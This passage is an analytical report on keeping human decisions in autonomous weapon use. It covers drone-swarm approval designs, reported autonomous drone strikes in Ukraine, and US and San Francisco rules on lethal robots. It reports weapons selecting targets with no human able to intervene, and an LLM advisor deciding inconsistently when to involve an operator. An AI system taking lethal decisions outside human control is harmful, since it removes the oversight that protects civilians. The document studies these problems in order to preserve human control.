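Requiring two out of three halves the number of wrong attacks and also blocks fewer lawful ones. Requiring all three is far safer for civilians, but it blocks a quarter of lawful attacks, so a commander will want to abandon it.

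However, officers who look at the same record will not judge independently, so three approvals may be worth little more than one. Giving the officers different evidence could help more than adding a fourth officer. Joint approval also worsens the queue problem from DARPA's trials, because each request takes up several people's time.

It is also unclear whether the officers would decide anything at the time of an attack. An interlock applies rules written before the mission, at machine speed, so three interlocks could allow an attack within a second while all three officers were asleep. This would still protect against an enemy who had hacked one interlock, which is one of the stated aims, but it would not be three human decisions. The system would count as a firing permit only if its rules referred the attack to each officer in person. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons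 to a later paper and list empirical validation as an open question.

### Asking a person only about the hard cases

Other designers try to save the operator's time by sending fewer requests. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes CAIRN, software for unarmed search-and-rescue drones. It refers a decision to a person if the action seems uncertain, costly or ethically difficult.

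CAIRN gives a probability to each of five search strategies, such as following trails or searching waterways. It then considers their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In one example, searching the region around the person's last known position has a probability of 65%, and the entropy is 1.61 bits. A drone may follow that strategy or switch to it without asking, but it needs permission to leave it. In another example, four strategies have between 21% and 23% each and the fifth has 12%. The entropy is 2.29 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32, and a drone may switch among the four leading strategies as long as it notifies the operator.

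So the drones get more freedom when the software is less certain. This makes sense for a search, because four strategies with nearly equal chances are about equally good, but it would be a terrible rule for choosing targets. If software gave a 45% chance that a figure was a fighter and a 43% chance that he was a farmer, a person would need to look.

CAIRN lets a drone make a two-minute detour to inspect a red object in a tree, but a task that would take much more time or other resources waits for approval from a person or a central planner. Three advisers built on language models review each plan for safety, ethics and regulations, and the operator decides if they cannot agree. The software also uses a language model to decide when to involve the operator. Cleland-Huang and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked twice whether a blue bicycle mattered in the search for a cyclist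 on a red one, and gave opposite answers. A similar error in judging whether a case is difficult could keep the case from reaching a person.

The team tested CAIRN in simulation. In the mission they describe, seven drones searched for a lost girl. One found a red hat by a lake, the operator approved a switch to searching the water, and a drone then found the girl on the shore. The team has not yet compared CAIRN with simpler methods such as searching a grid. An army could use a similar filter to decide which targets need a longer look or a second officer, as long as every target still went to at least one person.

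### When the link is lost

Guarded Swarms and AULA handle a robot's loss of contact in opposite ways. In Guarded Swarms, vehicles that lose contact switch to safe local behaviour until they receive a new mission. The planned hardware could also make a drone land if a radio tone stopped. An enemy with a jammer could therefore stop the swarm from attacking.

Under AULA, the commander sets limits on area, time and types of target before launch, and the robot has authority to act within them. If jamming cuts the link, the robot keeps that authority, and an order to stop cannot reach it until the link returns. This is reasonable for a rescue drone in the mountains, the worked example that Blycha and colleagues give. An armed robot under the same rule would still be acting on the permit it received before launch, like the one the lieutenant gave at dusk.

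A compromise would let a robot that lost its link finish an attack that a person had just approved, as long as the target stayed in view and the permit had not expired. The robot could not begin another attack. Nobody could call off the approved attack while the link was down, so the permit would have to be very short.

### What to log, and for whom

In Guarded Swarms, an investigator can trace each command back through the mission, the authorisation and the threat record to the original readings and the supervisor's identity. AULA would log each verdict with the version of the rules and a hash of the data behind it, to expose later tampering.

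A record of each command can still fail to show harm caused by the group. Six drones might crowd over one house while each correctly follows its own task. In *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) discuss civilian swarms, such as those that make deliveries or fight fires. They want logs of what each robot sensed and did, how the swarm was spread out, and every intervention by its operators. A governance board with the power to order changes would see summaries and could open the detailed logs. After an accident, the board would appoint independent investigators. An army could give a similar role to an inspector outside the unit that runs the swarm.

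In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) warns that organisations can reduce oversight to prompts that an operator must confirm, and then blame the operator for failures elsewhere in the system. Longo wants logs to preserve the reasons available at the time, so that reviewers can tell overload from misconduct and from reasonable disagreement about the rules. To help reviewers identify overload, the engagement record would also need to show how many requests were waiting, because an officer who approved an attack in two seconds may have had nine more in the queue.

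### Passing a permit from one robot to another

In Guarded Swarms, the supervisor authorises a mission against a target and the software picks the drone. Letting the software choose means another drone can take over if the first fails, but it also led to the collision. AULA would let a commander delegate authority to members of a swarm, with each step narrowing what the next member may do. She could cancel the authority of every member beneath her with one order.

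Even a narrow permit can allow many attacks if robots can copy it. If a robot may attack one truck and copies that permission to ten others, the swarm could attack eleven trucks. A permit for one attack should therefore exist in only one robot at a time, and a robot that passes it on should disable its own copy first. If the link failed during the transfer, the permit would be lost and someone would have to issue a new one. If the first robot instead kept its copy until the second confirmed receipt, both could end up with permission to fire.

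### Who sets the limits

Guarded Swarms uses lifetimes of 4, 10 and 15 seconds, which its developers chose themselves to allow for late readings while rejecting old ones. Cleland-Huang and colleagues set many of CAIRN's probabilities by hand and plan to refine them with emergency responders. AULA comes closest to making someone answerable for such choices, because it records the officer who approves a mission plan as the person who set its scope.

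In an armed swarm, these numbers would form part of the permit. An engineer who doubled the lifetime of a threat record would let officers approve attacks based on older evidence, and one who relaxed the camera rule would change what counts as a target. A commander should have to approve such changes by name before a mission, with their effect explained in seconds and metres. The software should also cancel any open permit if someone changes the limits during the mission, because the officer who gave it relied on the old ones.

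## Ukraine's drones and the loss of the last human decision

A drone that waits for a firing permit needs a working link to the person who gives it. In Ukraine, jamming cuts those links, each army hunts the other's pilots, and software finds thousands of possible targets a week. All three give an army a reason to approve an attack before the drone takes off. Two events that became public in 2026, a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut and a Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, suggest that drones have already killed people with no further human decision. The evidence for the Russian strike is much better.

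### Jammed links, lost pilots and long target lists

Jamming does the most harm at the end of a flight. A pilot who steers by live video may lose the picture a few hundred metres from a truck, and then lose the drone. If software can track the truck and steer the rest of the way, the attack can continue.

Jamming doesn't make autonomy inevitable, however. The New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) notes that pilots also control drones through fibre-optic cables. Radio jammers don't affect these cables, so the pilot can still see the drone's video and decide whether to strike, but the cable's length limits the drone's range.

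The shortage of pilots is harder to solve. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, while an elite Russian unit called Rubicon was hunting them. Frontline units have only 50–60% of the soldiers they should have. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said Ukraine needed to take drone operators off the battlefield. His near-term goal was to let them fly drones from anywhere in the country, and his final goal was full autonomy.

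The first goal, moving the pilot to safety, does not change who decides. In late 2025, Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days under remote control, and soldiers reloaded them every 48 hours. But a pilot far from the front depends even more on the link, so moving pilots back gives the enemy more reason to jam it.

The weekly number of targets alone does not force an army to give up human review. Ukraine's Avengers software searches drone and camera video and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about 71 an hour. At 30 seconds each, one desk staffed day and night could review them all in about 36 minutes of every hour. At five minutes each, the work would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 people working 40 hours each, which a national army can supply. Targets do not arrive evenly, however, so staff would fall behind during a major assault.

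Defence against incoming drones leaves much less time for human approval. The Cipher Brief describes Ukraine's Octopus interceptor as able to find and destroy Russian drones in the air without a person approving each interception, and argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths. Outlook India (2026) reports a more cautious arrangement for a new generation of Ukrainian interceptors, in which, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, the operator selects the incoming drone and gives the command, and the interceptor does the rest. The two accounts may describe different models or different modes. In either case, the usual target has nobody on board, so a mistaken interception is less likely to kill someone than a mistaken strike on a figure on a road.

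### Finishing a strike or choosing its target

News reports call many of these weapons "AI drones", a term that covers two very different uses of software. In terminal guidance, a person picks the target and the software flies the drone over the last stretch. Kramer calls this "last mile" AI, and both armies used it in several models before the newer drones appeared. In target selection, the software decides which object to hit.

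| Arrangement | Who picks the object | When that person last decides |
|---|---|---|
| Live piloting | Pilot, from video | Up to the moment of impact |
| Terminal guidance | Pilot, from video | When the software locks on |
| Stored coordinates | Mission planner | Before launch |
| Target selection | Software, from types it has learned | Before launch, about the area and the types only |

With terminal guidance, a human still permits the attack but may be unable to abort it. If a pilot locks onto a truck 500 metres away and the drone flies at 20 metres a second, it arrives 25 seconds later. A child could reach the truck in that time, and if the link is down, the pilot could neither see the child nor call off the attack. The pilot has at least looked at the truck and decided to attack it.

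The same equipment can do both jobs. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson computer in a Russian Shahed-type attack drone and believed the computer could recognise targets and guide the drone in the final stage without GPS. An inspector who finds such a computer in a wreck therefore knows only that the drone could process images. Smith writes in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the gap between the two kinds of weapon is narrower than most policymakers have wanted to admit, because the earlier kind could already navigate, keep going when jammed and complete the strike.

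Some drones fall between the two. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* summarises a Wall Street Journal account of three Ukrainian drones that flew towards a Russian position at night and determined among themselves when to strike. Even if a person had chosen the position, the timing could affect who was there when the drones struck.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

At a press event at the Ukrainian embassy in June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test of drones that chose their own targets. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) dates the test to 2024.

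Ten quadcopters took off towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, according to the Ukrainian news site Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. From then on, their operators had no video and no way to intervene. The drones searched an area people had chosen in advance and attacked what their software recognised. Kokhanovskyy said that everything they found there would be destroyed.

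Pilots later flew ordinary drones over the area to see what had happened. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* quotes Kokhanovskyy summing up the result as a couple of soldiers and one truck. Nobody has published footage of the attack.

The evidence is thin for such an important claim. Шподарева (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, cites New Scientist's report of what Kokhanovskyy said, and the many other articles about the test also go back to his account, so they do not corroborate one another. The number of dead also changed from "a couple" to "several" in Главком's report. Two months after the disclosure, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the test as unconfirmed.

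The inspection flight could show that men were dead but not what had killed them. On an active front, artillery or a piloted drone might have hit the same men or truck. The result also doesn't account for all ten drones. Unless several of them struck the same target, some found nothing, crashed, or hit something that the inspection missed. The news agency УНІАН's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* reports that Ars Technica questioned how well the drones chose targets compared with human pilots, and pointed to the danger for Ukraine's own troops and for civilians.

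If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, whoever launched the drones gave an area permit, like the one the lieutenant gave at dusk, and no one made a more specific decision before the drones attacked. A wounded soldier, or one with his hands up, would have been as much a target as a rifleman unless the software could tell them apart. The launchers might reasonably have believed that no civilians remained in that strip of the front. If so, that belief would have been the most important part of the permit, and an investigator would want to know what evidence they had for it.

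Kokhanovskyy said the army had not adopted the method because the defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) likewise describes the flight as a one-off test that Ukraine's current rules would not allow in regular use. But Kokhanovskyy said officials were discussing with arms companies whether to relax the restriction.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

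On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukraine's state news agency at first reported two deaths and nine injuries.

Kramer's account rests on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They believe that Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that station. It could stay on course by comparing its camera images with stored images of the terrain. Near the station, its software searched for an object it had learned to recognise, most likely a propane tank, and chose one to attack. The Insider reports that the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building beside the station, so it never reached a tank.

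Outsiders could check some of this account better than the rest:

| Claim | Evidence | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| The drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers | Ukrainian investigators found them in wreckage | Reporters photographed modules in two other drones, and Nvidia identified them |
| No pilot was steering by radio | Investigators found no antennas, and a group of about six drones sent no radio signals | Reporters saw the wreckage of the two other drones |
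| The software chose the final target | Officials read target types in the drone's unencrypted code | None reported |
| Russia was testing the system | Ukraine says it had found similar wreckage before 6 July and dates the tests to May | Russia has not publicly confirmed it |

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The link between that drone and the two that reporters saw therefore depends on Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in exposing Russian methods. That interest is not a reason to dismiss their account, because Nvidia confirmed one part of it and an investigator inventing an AI weapon would have little need to put the same computer in several wrecks.

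The missing antennas don't prove that the drone chose its target, because a drone flying to stored coordinates needs no antenna either. One that navigates by landmarks would also carry a camera and a computer. Only the code shows that this drone chose its target. If investigators shared a copy of the software and a record of where they found it, foreign engineers could run it on pictures of petrol stations and see what it selected. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, told Kramer that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. She said the strike would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians.

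Whether autonomy caused the deaths is a separate question. The drone hit a wall, so the immediate failure was in steering. A pilot with a live picture might have avoided the building and seen Bubynets running. The pilot might also have flown into the propane tanks, which could have killed more people. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at pumps and tanks at petrol stations, and at military recruitment centres. If people deliberately selected a civilian petrol station, requiring them to approve the final target would not have protected anyone, because they would have approved it.

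In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) asks who intended these deaths, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He writes that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. He therefore thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a weapon kills unforeseeably while it is out of contact. Others hold that whoever deploys a weapon remains responsible for what it does.

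The Zaporizhzhia strike is a poor example for Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument because, by the Ukrainian account, people selected the station as well as the category. A prosecutor could ask why they chose it and whom they expected to be there. Bakhmut fits his argument better, since nobody selected a particular object. Even there, a court could judge the decision to launch by asking whether the commander knew that the drones could not tell a fighter from a civilian. It would need a record of the area, the target types and what the commander knew about the people there. When a drone destroys itself, that record survives only if someone stored it before take-off.

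### A drone in Sweden that chose a vehicle

A winter trial in Sweden in 2026 openly showed the same division of work. BAE Systems Bofors, an arms maker, and Scaleout Systems, a Swedish start-up, flew a drone that found possible targets, worked out their positions and ranked them. It then flew to the top-ranked target, an armoured engineering vehicle, and dropped an explosive. Amir (2026) writes in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map that a human had drawn. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that people set parameters for engaging an armoured engineering vehicle.

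The drone searched for about 200 seconds and finished the mission in under 320. After someone pressed a button to start it, human input was optional. A pilot stood by but did not need to take over, so the drone had a human on the loop during the trial. The mission needed no communications, which the developers present as an advantage against jamming. But if the link were cut over a battlefield, the pilot could not take over, and the same mission would have no human in or on the loop.

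A map makes such a weapon safer only if the area inside it stays as its author believed it to be. This is true of a test range, where guards keep people out and the organisers know every vehicle, but not of a village. Based on the timings, a permit might also have added little delay in this case. If the drone had sent its ranked list to the pilot after searching and waited 30 seconds for a choice, the mission would have taken about a tenth longer.

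Supporters of such weapons make a stronger case when they compare them with artillery. Kramer reports an argument that armies should in future be required to put AI in their weapons, because a weapon that can check its target before striking is safer than a shell that hits whatever is there. This is persuasive when the alternative is an unguided shell, but the Ukrainian and Russian armies would often be replacing drones flown by human pilots, who can also check the target.

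Scaleout later tested what happens to data when the link fails. It connected a computer at an air base with another in a laboratory in Uppsala, then degraded and cut the laboratory's connection. The laboratory computer kept detecting objects and stored the results, then sent them in order of priority when the link returned. An army could keep a jammed robot's engagement records in the same way, if the robot came back. An attack drone that explodes on its target will never reconnect, so its operators would have to save its orders and software before launch and might never see what its camera recorded.

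### Delta and video of successful strikes

Ukraine's main shared information system for the war is Delta, a command-and-control system that gives units a common picture of the battlefield. Avengers works inside Delta and proposes targets. The Cipher Brief reports that people still validate these targets, decide which ones justify using scarce munitions, and manage escalation. Sharing information quickly makes the army more effective. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, a Hudson Institute report, Kasapoğlu says that unmanned systems, combat data and human command are combined into chains of attack that work at unprecedented speed.

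Drone units also upload video of their strikes to earn credit, which they can exchange for new equipment under a bonus scheme called ePoints. Commanders therefore have video of a large share of their successful attacks, which most armies have lacked. Reviewers can check a claimed hit against the footage, so a unit will find it hard to claim one it never made.

The same video is much less useful for judging whether an attack was lawful. It can show the strike and sometimes the seconds before it, but an engagement record would also need the reason for the attack and the details of its approval. A unit seeking credit gains nothing by supplying that information, and it has good reason not to upload an attack that went wrong.

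Suppose a unit makes 100 drone attacks, of which 40 hit military targets, 5 hit civilians and 55 miss. If it uploads only its military hits, headquarters sees 40 successes and no errors. A second unit with 40 military hits and no civilian ones would look identical. To compare the two, headquarters would need a record of every launch. It could give credit only to units whose uploads matched the number of drones they had received and used. An investigator could then ask for any missing videos.

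The credit rule may nevertheless discourage units from using the most autonomous weapons. The Bakhmut drones sent back no pictures, so a unit that used them would need a second drone overhead to film the results. Footage of a dead soldier would still not prove which drone had killed him. A unit that wants credit therefore has a reason to prefer a drone with a live camera feed, which a pilot can use to decide whether to strike. Nobody appears to have designed the rule for this purpose, and the effect would end if headquarters began to accept video from a separate observer.

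Strike video can also become training material for target recognition. If it shows only successful attacks, the software learns what a tank looks like just before a hit but little about the tractors and ambulances that pilots looked at and left alone. Videos of these refusals would be at least as useful for teaching the software what not to attack, and they would give the army evidence that its pilots do refuse.

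### Three ways to combine drones into one attack

When several drones attack together, they need a rule for combining their separate findings into a decision to attack. Burak Oktenli argues in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) that engineers and commanders fix this rule long before the drones fly. The rule also determines where a human can make a decision, and a commander cannot later claim to have made one that the design never required.

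Oktenli describes three patterns. In the first, a small group attacks only when every member's targeting threshold has been reached. He compares this with small Ukrainian teams early in the war, whose explicit confirmations made it fairly easy to trace who decided. In the second, a large operation succeeds when enough drones reach their targets, and its planners accept that many will not. Responsibility spreads across the operation, and no single drone's conduct shows whether the operation was lawful. In the third, a lead drone decides and the others follow. Investigators can ask whether the person who set the lead drone's limits understood what the followers would do.

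The patterns also produce different kinds of error. Suppose each of ten drones has a 5% chance of mistaking something else for a target, and in the second pattern each drone attacks on its own.

| Pattern | Chance of at least one wrong attack | Drones likely to be wrong together | Whose decision to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must agree | Almost none if errors are independent; up to 5% if all share the same fault | All ten | The operators who confirmed, or whoever set the thresholds |
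| Enough must succeed | 40% | Usually one | The commander who launched the group and accepted its error rate |
| One leads | 5% | All ten | Whoever set the leader's limits |

The second and third patterns both average half a wrong attack per mission. In the second, a commander would see frequent single mistakes, each easy to dismiss, while in the third she would see none for many missions and then ten drones would hit the same house. An army that counted only successful missions would notice neither problem in time, because a mission in the second pattern can succeed and still include a wrong attack.

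The first pattern is traceable only if a person makes each confirmation, because a threshold checked by software is not a human decision. The early Ukrainian teams Oktenli describes are reassuring because they included people. If an army keeps the rule but removes the people, the log will still contain ten confirmations, and an investigator will have to look for whoever chose the threshold.

Neither reported event fits the patterns neatly. There is no evidence that the ten drones near Bakhmut coordinated their attacks. The six or so drones over Zaporizhzhia sent no radio signals, so they probably could not have coordinated by radio in flight. Both groups look more like separate weapons launched together than a swarm. The people who chose the area, target types and launch time are most clearly responsible for them.

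Oktenli wants armies to examine the combination rule during the legal review of new weapons already required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty on the law of war. Before a drone flies, the reviewer should be able to say where a human makes a judgement in each of its modes. He also wants tamper-evident records of when sensors disagreed, what probability the software assigned to each identification and whether it revised that identification. But he warns that an enemy could gradually distort a swarm's picture of its surroundings over weeks without making the records inconsistent. In a shared system like Delta, a false entry could mislead every unit that uses it.

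### Has approval become a formality?

The Cipher Brief argues that Ukraine has preserved human approval in name while the conditions that make it meaningful have eroded. Its evidence is the number of targets, staff exhaustion and the reported approvals in Gaza. It gives no figure for how long Ukrainian officers spend on a target or how many they refuse. Its own account of scarce munitions also counts against the claim, since an army that can't strike everything on the list has to choose among targets, which takes at least some attention.

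Major Danylo Polozhukhno, of a Ukrainian drone regiment that had no part in the Bakhmut test, described a stricter practice to New Scientist. He said his unit's drones can lock onto targets and steer themselves over the last metres, but do not select and strike targets without an operator. His statement is good evidence of his regiment's rules but weaker evidence that pilots always follow them, because an officer is unlikely to tell a journalist that his pilots break the rules.

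Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's attack on Russian airbases on 1 June 2025, is better evidence that using many drones does not by itself rule out human control. About 100 small drones struck bases across several time zones, reportedly with one pilot for each drone. Ukraine had months to prepare and hid the drones near their targets, so ordinary units could not easily copy the method. In a British trial in Wales, eight drones found and tracked targets as a group but needed a person's approval to strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026). The trial shows that designers can build the permit into a small swarm, but it does not show that the permit would still work under heavy jamming.

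Pilots and analysts also play different parts in selecting a target. A pilot who searches by camera, finds a truck and locks onto it has done most of the selecting. An analyst who works through an Avengers list starts with the machine's answer, unlike the participants in the laboratory experiments, and can accept it without looking. The charge that human approval is only nominal is therefore more plausible for the analyst, even though the pilot has less time.

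Ukraine's ban on full autonomy is under more pressure than the public statements suggest. After leaving office, Fedorov said that Ukraine's forces were testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza reports no known deaths from those attacks. Either the ban has an exception for tests, or the forces have already begun to depart from it. Ukraine could answer part of the charge by publishing how many of Avengers' proposals its analysts refuse and how often they open the original video before deciding.

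## Government rules that require a human decision

Ukraine's ban on full autonomy comes from a defence ministry rule that officials have discussed relaxing. The United States, Britain, the UN's expert group and the San Francisco police have also written down what they expect a human to do. Of these texts, only the San Francisco police's draft policy required a named official to approve each lethal use of a robot.

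| Text | Approval for each attack? | Who decides | What someone must record or disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No | Senior officials approve the weapon; commanders decide how to use it | Technology that staff can audit; reports to Congress, but none on each attack |
| San Francisco police draft (2022) | Yes, for lethal force | The chief or one of two kinds of senior deputy | Yearly public report on use, complaints and violations |
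| UK policy (2022) | Not expressly | Depends on the context | No public report on each attack |
| UN experts' report (September 2026) | No | Left to each state | Traceability dropped from the text |

San Francisco's robots are also the only ones in the table that cannot choose a target. An officer drives them by remote control.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper, the US government called the word flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

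Judgement in this sense covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and it doesn't require a person in the loop. The lieutenant at the fuel depot exercises judgement when she sets the robot's limits at dusk. Senior officials decide whether that is enough for a gun that fires at people when they review the weapon.

The directive's definitions come closer to describing a firing permit. They define a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. The lieutenant selected a type of target, "armed person", so the depot robot is autonomous under the directive. It would be semi-autonomous if it could fire only at the figure she approved at 02:10. A swarm commander who approved five identified men together would also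 be using a semi-autonomous weapon, but one who approved every armed man in a street would not.

The semi-autonomous category is broad. Software may find, identify and rank targets and choose when to fire, as long as the operator selects the targets. The directive does not set a minimum time for that decision or require the operator to review any evidence, so an officer who accepted a name from a list after 20 seconds would still have selected the target. A homing missile that finds its target after launch also qualifies if the crew's procedures maximize the likelihood that its seeker will detect only what the operator chose.

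Targeting software also fits the directive badly, because the directive regulates weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls for an update instead. Either approach could leave the important boundary vague unless it specified how much an officer must examine before the Pentagon considers her to have selected a target.

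### Three officials approve the weapon

The Pentagon applies its strictest check years before an autonomous weapon is fired. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same officials must approve it again before it enters service, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

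At the first review they check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate judgement, keeps engagements within the time and area the commander intends, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second review they want test results under realistic conditions, trained operators, a completed legal review, and a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings and use. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the environment requires a new review. For example, an army could not lawfully use software approved for ships at sea to find trucks in a city under the old approval.

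All semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. The exemptions for supervised weapons apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. A gun like Phalanx that shoots down missiles can therefore be exempt, but the depot robot cannot.

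The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesman told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense suggested that either no programme had combined the features that trigger a review or the Pentagon had granted a waiver. When the revised directive came out in 2023, Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible policy office, told Breaking Defense that it did not prohibit developing any particular weapon. That October, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was unwilling to discuss its reviews. The detailed procedure is public, but outsiders can't tell how often officials have used it or what they have refused.

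A law reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the secretary of defence to notify Congress of waivers under that directive. Other laws require that Congress receive an explanation of any change to the directive within 30 days, and a yearly report until 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. These reports cover decisions about weapons, so they would not show Congress whether a particular officer looked before firing.

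The directive calls for technology that is "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". A developer could meet that requirement with a good log of every engagement, but the directive doesn't specify what the log must contain or how long the army must keep it. It also doesn't define "relevant personnel", a term unlikely to include a foreign inspector of the kind Gubrud and Altmann envisage.

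KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed one official from each of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

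The sample was only ten officials, some of their projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The guidelines are also a memo, which carries less force than a directive. But the directive itself makes monitoring a condition of fielding an autonomous weapon, so if an official on a weapon project doesn't know whether monitoring will happen, the senior reviewers ought to catch that gap.

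### The Pentagon's changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rule.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) aims to speed up the military's use of AI while keeping it consistent with the chain of command. It requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition. A commander who reviewed the results the next morning and changed the settings might also satisfy it, but that would be too late to prevent the weapon from killing people overnight.

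The order also tells agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that troops depend on, or change it materially without the government's approval. A supplier could still build a lock that opens only for a valid permit, but it could not keep control of that lock. It could not stop a future commander from removing the lock, so any protection against removal would have to come from the directive or from Congress.

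A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, warned Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update to the directive. Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. According to the U.S. Senate page that summarises his letter, he also asked how the directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether an enemy might provoke an accident so that a host country closed its bases to American forces. The risk of losing bases gives the Pentagon a self-interested reason to keep a person in the decision, because one wrong attack on an ally's territory could do more harm than many slow attacks.

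Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate's draft defence bill would regulate autonomous weapons and military AI, though it largely supports wider use of AI. The House version is less detailed but would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive. Neither version was certain to become law.

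The Pentagon's targeting doctrine has meanwhile gone further than the directive. The Pentagon approved a revision in April without public notice. Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV reprinted Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision describes current practice as humans initiating actions, but it envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that fast wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

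A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This goes further than the directive requires, but it describes the department's practice, which a later official could change without revising any rule. The doctrine, by contrast, guides what officers plan for. The new chapter is about the future of targeting, so it and the official's statement could both be true for now.

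### San Francisco's police robots

In 2022 San Francisco wrote the kind of rule requiring a human decision that the Pentagon has avoided. A California law, Assembly Bill 481, requires police forces to get their elected governing body's approval for a written policy on military equipment, which includes remotely controlled robots. The San Francisco police had 17 such robots, mostly for inspecting suspected bombs and dangerous places.

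Aaron Peskin, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, first proposed a sentence forbidding robots to use force against anyone. The police removed it. Their draft allowed a robot to kill if someone's death was imminent and the danger outweighed any other option for using force. Officers first had to try other force or de-escalation, or conclude that these would not work. Only the chief of police, an assistant chief or the deputy chief of special operations could authorise a robot to kill.

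San Francisco's police said they had no plans to give robots guns but wanted to be able to attach explosives to them, as police in Dallas had done in 2016 to kill a gunman who had shot several officers. The city's supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three on 29 November 2022. After a week of protest, they banned the lethal use of robots for the time being and sent the matter back to a committee.

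The draft met several of the requirements for a good firing permit. It named the officials, applied to each use and set conditions for them to judge on the facts of that day. An officer would have controlled the robot throughout and could have held back if the suspect surrendered after the chief gave permission. But the robot would not have enforced any of these requirements. The draft did not require a lock to stop the operator from detonating the charge without calling the chief, so the rule depended on discipline and on an inquiry afterwards.

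A chief is less likely to act in panic than a frightened officer at the scene, and much easier for voters to hold to account. But she may be across the city, relying on what the officers at the scene tell her. Waiting a few minutes for her decision is tolerable for an event that might happen once in a decade, but a handful of officials could not decide every request from a swarm that sent 200 an hour.

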